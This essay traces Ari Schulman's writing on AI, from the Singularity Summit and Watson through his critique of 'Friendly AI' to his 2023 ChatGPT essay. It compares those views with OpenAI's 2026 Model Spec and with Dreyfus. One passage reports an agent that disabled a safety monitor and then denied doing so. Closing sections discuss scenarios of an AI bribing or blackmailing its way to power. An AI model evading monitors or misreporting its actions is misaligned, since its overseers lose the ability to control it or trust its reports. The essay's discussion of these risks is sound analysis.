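*Singularity Summit Postscript*, a post on another blog, preserves his closing verdict at length. Schulman wrote that people crowded around famous speakers and that the final panel was about personalities rather than ideas. Ray Kurzweil, the star of the event, gave improvised comments one day and a list of replies to critics the next. The organizers had copied the format of an academic conference, but Schulman thought they were running a movement with goals to achieve. He suggested seminars instead of lectures, because the people he met wanted to discuss what they were all engaged in.

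This is good reporting on the movement's culture, and it is fairer than it might have been, since Schulman praised the organization and sympathized with the audience. But it has no bearing on whether the movement's predictions were true, because people who gather around a celebrity can still be right about computers.

The technical doubt is most detailed in a post, very probably by Schulman, about Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. The New Atlantis (2011) published it the day after the match. The writer reported having studied AI academically and programmed it professionally. Watson had answered "Toronto" to a clue about a U.S. city whose two largest airports are named for a hero and a battle of the Second World War. The right answer was Chicago, but the clue contained no word closely associated with that city, so a player had to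 combine several facts. Asked about a gymnast's anatomical oddity, Watson answered "leg", when the oddity was that he was missing one. The writer concluded that Watson matched keywords statistically and understood very little of what a sentence meant. In the writer's view, Watson had brought people no closer to the computer in Star Trek, which they can simply talk to, and humour would be just about the last thing AI achieved.

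Commenters made some fair corrections. For instance, Watson could not hear its opponents, so repeating one of their wrong answers was not a failure to understand language. One reader asked whether Watson's methods for weighing evidence would be useful outside the game, a better question than how clever Watson was. The post holds up well as a description of Watson, but it was a poor guide to the future, because language models, which also learn statistically from text, now handle the kind of puns and chains of inference that Watson could not. Schulman's case against transhumanism would be seriously weakened if it had depended on doubts like these.

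### The case against engineering benevolence

A few months later, Adam Keiper and Schulman published *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a reply to an essay by Rubin on the morality of machines. They shared Rubin's interest in what the wish for moral machines reveals about the people who have it. Friendly AI was an early name for the project of building very capable AI whose goals are good for people, and its best-known advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute.

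Keiper and Schulman begin by admitting that the subject could be a waste of time, since most old predictions about the future look foolish. They had two reasons for taking it up anyway. The first was that advocates of a machine future had think tanks, university projects and a growing audience, and somebody should answer them. The second was that armed forces were already using robots with some autonomy, such as the Predator drone. Military doctrine required a person to approve each use of force, but Keiper and Schulman feared that commanders would come to see that person as an intolerable delay.

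Keiper and Schulman begin their main argument with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and let it protect itself when this conflicts with neither duty. Asimov built his stories on loopholes in these laws. Yudkowsky objected that such laws restrain a machine that may want something else, and argued that engineers should instead create one that wants to be good. He defined a friendly being as one that does what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of anyone's personal environment, and that tries to do something about such harms when it sees them. Keiper and Schulman remark that this is almost the same as Asimov's first two laws, except that the robot is now supposed to want to follow them.

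They test the definition on a robot babysitter. A child asks for ice cream. Eating it causes none of the listed harms, so the robot should presumably say yes. But too much fat and sugar is bad for children, and so is too little fat. The child may not have had dinner, or may be very sad. If he starts eating without permission, should the robot stop him, and with how much force? To guarantee that it acted rightly, the robot would first have to settle open questions in medicine, psychology and parenting. In a harder case, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting the gunman. The robot will violate the definition whatever it does, and the right choice may change if the gunman turns out to be a police officer.

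Better prediction alone would not solve such cases. Even a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, needs to know how much each outcome is worth, and people disagree about that. Keiper and Schulman hold that dilemmas are a permanent part of moral life because goods conflict and knowledge is limited. They conclude that moral reasoning "will always be essential but unfinished", though a programmer would have to finish it to guarantee good behaviour.

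This argument is persuasive against infallible machines but weaker against merely good ones. Babysitters have not settled the science of nutrition, but parents hire them because they have reasonable judgement and will call if something goes wrong. If ethics is always unfinished, every trustworthy person manages without a complete theory, and Keiper and Schulman do not show that a machine could not do the same.

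Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they also argue that only living things have needs, and that things matter to an animal only because it feels hunger, fear and love. They conclude that a machine without such longings, however rational, could never understand ours and so "cannot be our friend". This may be true of friendship, but Yudkowsky was using "friendly" to describe how a machine behaves toward people, and a person can benefit from a machine that does not share his needs.

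The essay is most original on responsibility. Keiper and Schulman suspect that people want moral machines because they think they deserve comfort but are too flawed to secure it themselves. They imagine that people freed from labour might become artists and thinkers, or might become like the idle passengers of the film *WALL-E*, who have lost the energy even for pleasure. Both pictures depend on the idea that people would find out what they really are once machines did the difficult things. Keiper and Schulman reply that people are always part beast and part god, and are therefore "stuck, that is, with virtue". On this view, choosing well is part of a human life, so a machine that took over the choosing would deprive people of something even if it always chose correctly. Kass had made a similar point about pills that replace effort.

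### What the friendly-AI researchers could reply

Keiper and Schulman say that friendly-AI theorists thought robots just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent, and they misrepresent Yudkowsky as expecting machines too mature to bother wiping people out. The sentence they quote begins with an AI that does try to exterminate humanity, and he calls it silly to think the AI would make speeches about it. Ronald Bailey of Reason, whose report on the 2009 summit appears in another post, *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), explained the institute's fear more accurately. The institute feared that, without great care, AIs might develop values on which human beings are just matter better used as computing material.

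The researchers' strongest reply rests on this fear. Companies and armies will build powerful systems whether or not philosophers have finished with ethics, and a system will still pursue something if its makers decline to choose good goals for it. Rubin had dismissed the related claim that "they" will build such machines if "we" don't. He thought that as long as people could refuse, they should first ask whether the machines were worth having. That was reasonable advice in 2003, but Keiper and Schulman were in a weaker position to repeat it, because one of their reasons for writing was that autonomous robots had already arrived. Someone had to decide how those robots should behave, and learning that ethics is unfinished would give that person no guidance beyond keeping a human in charge.

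Yudkowsky did not think he could write down a complete list of human values either. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he had proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This avoids having to solve ethics in advance, but the AI would act on its own estimate of what people would choose, and they might not recognize the choice as theirs.

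### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers now face these questions in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Yudkowsky had likewise wanted machines to follow the spirit of a request as well as its letter.

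The Spec handles the babysitter example better than his definition did. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct an application within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A model looking after a child would therefore start from what the parents had decided about ice cream, and could ask if they had not said. It would mainly have to determine whose decision this was, rather than resolve the science of nutrition. OpenAI has also given up the ambition that Keiper and Schulman found most objectionable. It says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is not a goal for its models to pursue autonomously.

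Their point about dilemmas still applies. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the five values often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases like the armed robot's. There is also still no moral consensus. OpenAI, a private company, has to decide where to set the firm limits, although it has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

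Keiper and Schulman were also right that nobody could guarantee good behaviour, though for a different reason than the one they gave. When OpenAI measured how well its models followed an earlier version of the Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the October update OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent disabled a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. The developers knew what they wanted but could not reliably train it into the system. Hardly anyone thinks the agent was right, so the failure didn't come from an unsolved problem in ethics. Yudkowsky's demand that engineers shape a machine's goals was a response to this kind of failure, which the 2011 essay barely addresses.

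The essay also warned of an "AI Nanny", a phrase from the researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected machines to know what was good for people better than people did. OpenAI tries to rule out such an AI. In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might feel on reflection, for example about sending an angry email, and to raise the matter when appropriate. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI thus accepts part of Yudkowsky's idea of consulting people's better-informed wishes, but leaves the decision with the user. The model must also support human attempts to correct it or shut it down.

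OpenAI's account of care is similarly modest. OpenAI asks the model to attend to the circumstances of the people affected, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work. A machine might do all of this without longings of its own. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI dropped an older instruction to love humanity, but Keiper and Schulman could answer that a being with no needs could not have obeyed it.

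OpenAI's Model Spec does least to answer the objection about the passengers in *WALL-E*. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, but this is a default, and users can change most defaults. Someone can ask a model to plan his week, write to his friends and settle his quarrels, and a model that follows his intent will generally help. He loses no rights, and OpenAI would not count the model's help as misbehaviour. But if Keiper and Schulman are right about virtue, he is giving up the practice that would make him better at living, and a more obedient model would make that easier.

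## The 2023 essay on ChatGPT and its debt to Hubert Dreyfus

In 2011, Keiper and Schulman could discuss conversational machines only as a future possibility. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following summer Schulman told readers of The New Atlantis to believe the hype. To explain why, he turned to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom he had not named in his 2009 essay.

### Dreyfus on what rules leave out

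In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) asked how far a digital computer could do the simple things that children do, such as reading sentences and recognizing patterns, and set aside whether a robot could fall in love or be conscious. AI researchers had begun well and then stalled. One much-praised chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Dreyfus thought the trouble was that programmers had to give a computer separate, unambiguous facts and explicit rules for combining them.

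Dreyfus gives the example of a man betting on horses, who usually considers the horse's age, its past races and its jockey. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, but one that ignores most of them will sometimes miss what a person would notice.

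Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that giving a program rules for picking out the relevant facts leads to a regress, because relevance depends on the situation. To recognize a situation, the program has to know which facts count, and to know that, it has to recognize a wider situation. For people, the regress stops at a shared human way of life, which nobody learns as a list of facts.

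Dreyfus thought people manage this because they have bodies and needs. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until his body takes over, and Dreyfus denied that the practised driver still follows the same rules unconsciously. Someone who expects water but sips milk tastes neither for a moment, because what he expects shapes what he tastes. Needs make some facts stand out. In an example Dreyfus borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a man who wants to win his bet on a horse race sees a danger in the news that the jockey's mother has died. A computer would have to test that fact alongside the election of the jockey's cousin as dogcatcher.

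This explained why computers did well at logic, which people had thought uniquely human, and badly at recognizing patterns, which animals can do. Dreyfus called this an irony. In a 1965 table of intelligent activities, he listed "None" as the suitable kind of program for the group that included translation between natural languages.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and angry reply, the AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of concluding that no method could work because he himself could not imagine how one would. That was a fair objection to the table. But Dreyfus had left a gap in his case that matters for what came later. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that a different type of computer might work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. In 1972 he also allowed that a machine with a baby's reflexes, left to learn,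 might escape the regress, though he doubted it would and said that nobody in AI was trying this.

### From background to posture

In *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* (2023), Schulman calls this unstated background a "posture" and sums up the traditional view as "People have a posture and computers don't." His example comes from Wittgenstein by way of Dreyfus. Hardly anyone keeps in mind the sentence "The world is more than five minutes old" and reasons for believing it. People just act as if the world has been here for some time. One could derive endless statements from that stance, so nobody could write them all into a program.

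Schulman keeps little of what Dreyfus said about the body, even though the word "posture" sounds bodily. He mentions small robots that learned soccer by trial and error, but as an example of how easily the new AI picks up skills, and he does not connect trained movement with posture. He also does not discuss the wants that make one fact matter more than another. He does keep the idea that our grasp of the world is mostly unstated and has no natural end. A machine might pick up unstated knowledge from text, but it could not get a body that way, so a chatbot could meet Schulman's standard much more easily than Dreyfus's.

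### ELIZA, a neural net and Cyc

Schulman had good reasons for doubt. Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, a program of a few hundred lines, imitated a therapist by repeating users' words back to them. Users asked to be alone with it and told it their secrets, even after Weizenbaum had explained that it understood nothing. Schulman calls this the man-behind-the-curtain effect, in which a dazzling machine turns out to depend on a trick or hidden human work. His other examples include the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" of 1770 with a man inside, and Deep Blue, which IBM's engineers tuned specifically to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

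Schulman had also worked with a neural net, a program that learns patterns from examples. As a student in the 2000s, he built a course-planning app that used one to match lists of textbooks to their Amazon entries, which earned him some referral fees. But whenever he corrected one set of false matches, he created three more, and he couldn't imagine building anything grand out of such parts.

At Cycorp his title was Ontological Engineer, and he added to Cyc's hand-written store of knowledge, on which the company says it has spent 2,000 person-years. This was the approach Dreyfus had thought hopeless. Schulman enjoyed the work and still respects Cyc, which can show every step of its reasoning. He illustrates its strength with a question:

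How tall was the president when JFK was born?

Search engines of the time usually answered 49 feet. They looked for whatever was most strongly associated with "tall", "JFK" and "born", and found the elevation of Brookline, Massachusetts, Kennedy's birthplace. Cyc could infer that Kennedy was born in 1917, that Woodrow Wilson was president then, and that Wilson was 5'11", but only if engineers had entered those facts and the user had translated the question into Cyc's logical language. ChatGPT answered the question in plain English. It also inferred, without further clarification, that "president" meant the president of the United States rather than of Mexico or a union.

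Schulman's other example is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the coat or the tub. A listener immediately picks the coat, because a bathtub is a sensible place to dry one. If the speaker had said "because it was empty", "it" would be the tub, though the sentence has the same structure. ChatGPT typically interprets the raincoat sentence correctly.

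The raincoat example tests Dreyfus's argument better than the question about Kennedy, which Cyc could already answer. A sensible reply to one such sentence proves little, because the model's training data may have included similar puzzles. But users can make up as many of these sentences as they like and usually get sensible replies, which is harder to explain that way.

### Why transformers looked different

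ChatGPT uses a transformer, a neural-network design that represents each word's meaning based on the words around it. Developers don't program in facts about things such as raincoats, but train it by repeatedly having it predict the next piece of a text and adjusting it when it is wrong.

Schulman's main argument compares what a machine can do with how it does it. In earlier AI, he found that the ability was either an illusion, as with ELIZA, or real but narrow and required enormous human effort, as with Deep Blue. With transformers, he finds that both the abilities and the way machines acquire them are flexible, implicit and general. The same system can pass law and medical exams and explain a green card application in a sonnet, and the same design also handles images and sound. The New York Times had trained tiny versions on a laptop in a few hours, one of them on Star Trek scripts. Schulman's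 concern with method continues from 2009, when he refused to take good answers as proof of thought without asking how the machine produced them.

Some of the technical detail is shaky. Schulman rejects the phrase "glorified autocomplete" because older autocomplete worked a few characters at a time, but ChatGPT also writes by predicting one small piece after another. ChatGPT also still depends on unseen people, the millions who wrote its training text and the workers who rated its answers. But none of them prepared it for a particular user's raincoat as IBM's engineers prepared Deep Blue for Kasparov, so the comparison still holds.

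Schulman admits that ChatGPT contradicts itself and invents sources, and says that Cyc is still better where reliability matters most. He replies with a standard set by the sceptic Mark Halpern, who wrote in The New Atlantis in 2006 that the mark of thinking is a responsive answer rather than a correct one, and that no computer had come anywhere near it. Schulman asks whether that is still true. He is impressed even by mistakes such as the extra fingers in AI pictures, which look to him like the errors of a foreign intelligence trying to fit parts into a whole in a world where it has never lived. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski also compared chatbots to a space alien in 2023, in a passage quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

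This was a change for the journal as well as for Schulman. Only two years earlier, William Hasselberger had argued in The New Atlantis, in *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, that the hype about deep learning missed a basic feature of human intelligence.

### A posture without consciousness

Schulman writes that ChatGPT shows what "we would ordinarily deem a posture", and that this seems to give it a grasp of the world. But he denies that transformers are conscious, and so concludes that they lack intelligence in the full sense. He thinks people who see consciousness in ChatGPT are deceived.

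Schulman gives no real argument for denying that ChatGPT is conscious. The closest he comes is the example of ELIZA, which is a good reason to distrust the feeling that somebody is there but can't show that nobody is. He also spends most of the essay explaining why transformers are unlike ELIZA. He could have made a stronger argument from the training data. Models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything, and its statements about itself are very weak evidence. That argument would justify withholding belief, but not his flat "not conscious", which is also hard to reconcile with his 2009 view that nobody can observe another being's experience.

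The step from "not conscious" to "not intelligent in the full sense" also needs support. If ChatGPT knows what was wet, it is unclear why feeling nothing would make it know this less fully.

A follower of Dreyfus would probably reject the first half of Schulman's position. Dreyfus thought the background came from having purposes and a body that copes with things, so it was more than unstated information. On this view, nothing is at stake for ChatGPT in whether the coat dries, and it has learned how people with a posture talk without having one itself. Dreyfus later considered neural networks too. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, written with his brother Stuart, sets out two opposed visions of what computers could be. He came to hold that people are much more holistic than neural nets.

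A functionalist, who holds that a mind needs only the right functioning, would object from the opposite side. On this view, a system that uses unstated context as people do, across an open-ended range of cases, has a posture, and calling it a "persuasive imitation", as Schulman sometimes does, adds nothing. The functionalist can still deny that ChatGPT is conscious, but has to say which function is missing, perhaps lasting memory, needs of its own, or some way of keeping track of its own states. The denial would then hold only until engineers supplied that function.

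Schulman can't easily accept either answer. If he sides with Dreyfus, he has to take back the word "posture", which he introduced to explain why the raincoat sentence no longer defeats computers. If he sides with the functionalist, his claim about consciousness applies only to the software of 2023. His position is coherent if understanding is possible without experience, as many philosophers think it is, but he would have to argue for that.

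### What newer tests add

The Dreyfusian reply is most interesting if lacking a body affects what models do. Otherwise it becomes a claim about inner life, the subject Dreyfus had wanted to avoid. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

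Such inconsistency looks like evidence against a posture, since a person who understands the raincoat sentence on Monday does not usually get it wrong on Tuesday. But part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only about 89% of the time. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy tasks, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong. And the exam barely tests unstated context, since only 16 of its questions concern common sense about the physical world and eight concern cause and effect.

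It reveals more about vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In one question the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground without steam rising from them. In another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

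Dreyfus would have recognized this pattern, in which AI has produced computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow but still miscounts mugs. The pattern also fits his view that people see a scene as a whole instead of working it out from details. But the best models now fail only a few of these questions on a single try, and they may fail because of how they take in images rather than because they lack a body. Dreyfus also thought language depended on a body, and the evidence is clearly against him there, since models without one now translate and converse.

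### Risk, jobs and social media

Schulman thought that people who believed in the new AI were already worrying about it too narrowly. Some wanted to treat it as a "misinformation problem" or a "privacy problem", as they had with social media. He blamed this habit on what he called the Tech Backlash. Its leaders claimed that Facebook's targeted advertising could control minds, for which he said there was never any evidence, and then proposed modest repairs such as better privacy rules and more transparent advertising. This let the companies promise to do better, when the public might have asked whether the product itself was bad.

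Schulman thinks social media has proven to be "inherently antihuman". He thought it too early to say the same of AI, but not too early to suspect that AI would disrupt life far more. His view reflects the journal's old worry about dehumanization, and it raises a question that privacy law can't answer. But he gives no proof here that social media is antihuman, though he demands proof from his opponents that advertising swayed voters.

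Schulman thought AI was more likely to upend jobs than to cause extinction, but he did not say which jobs or how soon. Others in the same symposium also wrote about jobs, including Brian J. A. Boyd. According to the journal's listing in *Mind & Human Nature*, Boyd asked whether anyone should celebrate if AI destroys jobs that are already pointless.

Schulman called the worry about extinction right but said it was still difficult to imagine a plausible path from the new AI to a machine takeover. Papert's complaint about Dreyfus applies here too, because a path may exist that nobody has yet imagined, and Schulman's qualifier "as of yet" suggests he knew this.

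Adam Elkus is more dismissive in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, from the same symposium. He considers a story in which an AI with no body bribes, blackmails and persuades its way to power. He argues that the people who tell this story overrate raw intelligence because they are intellectuals, and forget what the military theorist Clausewitz called friction, the countless ways the world, and especially other people, can obstruct a plan. Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine almost alone, and his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. Uber and Lyft drivers learned to raise fares by tricking the software that managed them. A machine that tried to manipulate humanity would meet liars and hucksters everywhere, many of them with their own AI.

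Elkus acknowledges that this does not decisively refute the fear of catastrophe. His doubt depends on human nature, so it would apply to a machine of any intelligence, while Schulman's could disappear as the technology improves. But the example of Putin also supports the fear. He did not get what he wanted, and the war has still killed enormous numbers of people. A machine could likewise fail to rule the world and do terrible harm in the attempt.

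By 2026, parts of a path to extinction had become easier to imagine. The attacks by AI systems that Lindsey reported need no human accomplice, so Elkus's friction would slow them less. They are not a route to extinction by themselves, since an AI that breaks into computers would still have to turn that access into lasting power over people trying to stop it. Schulman's remark was about the systems of summer 2023, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his opinion of today's. His seat on the AI ethics council does not show whether he still finds the path hard to imagine.
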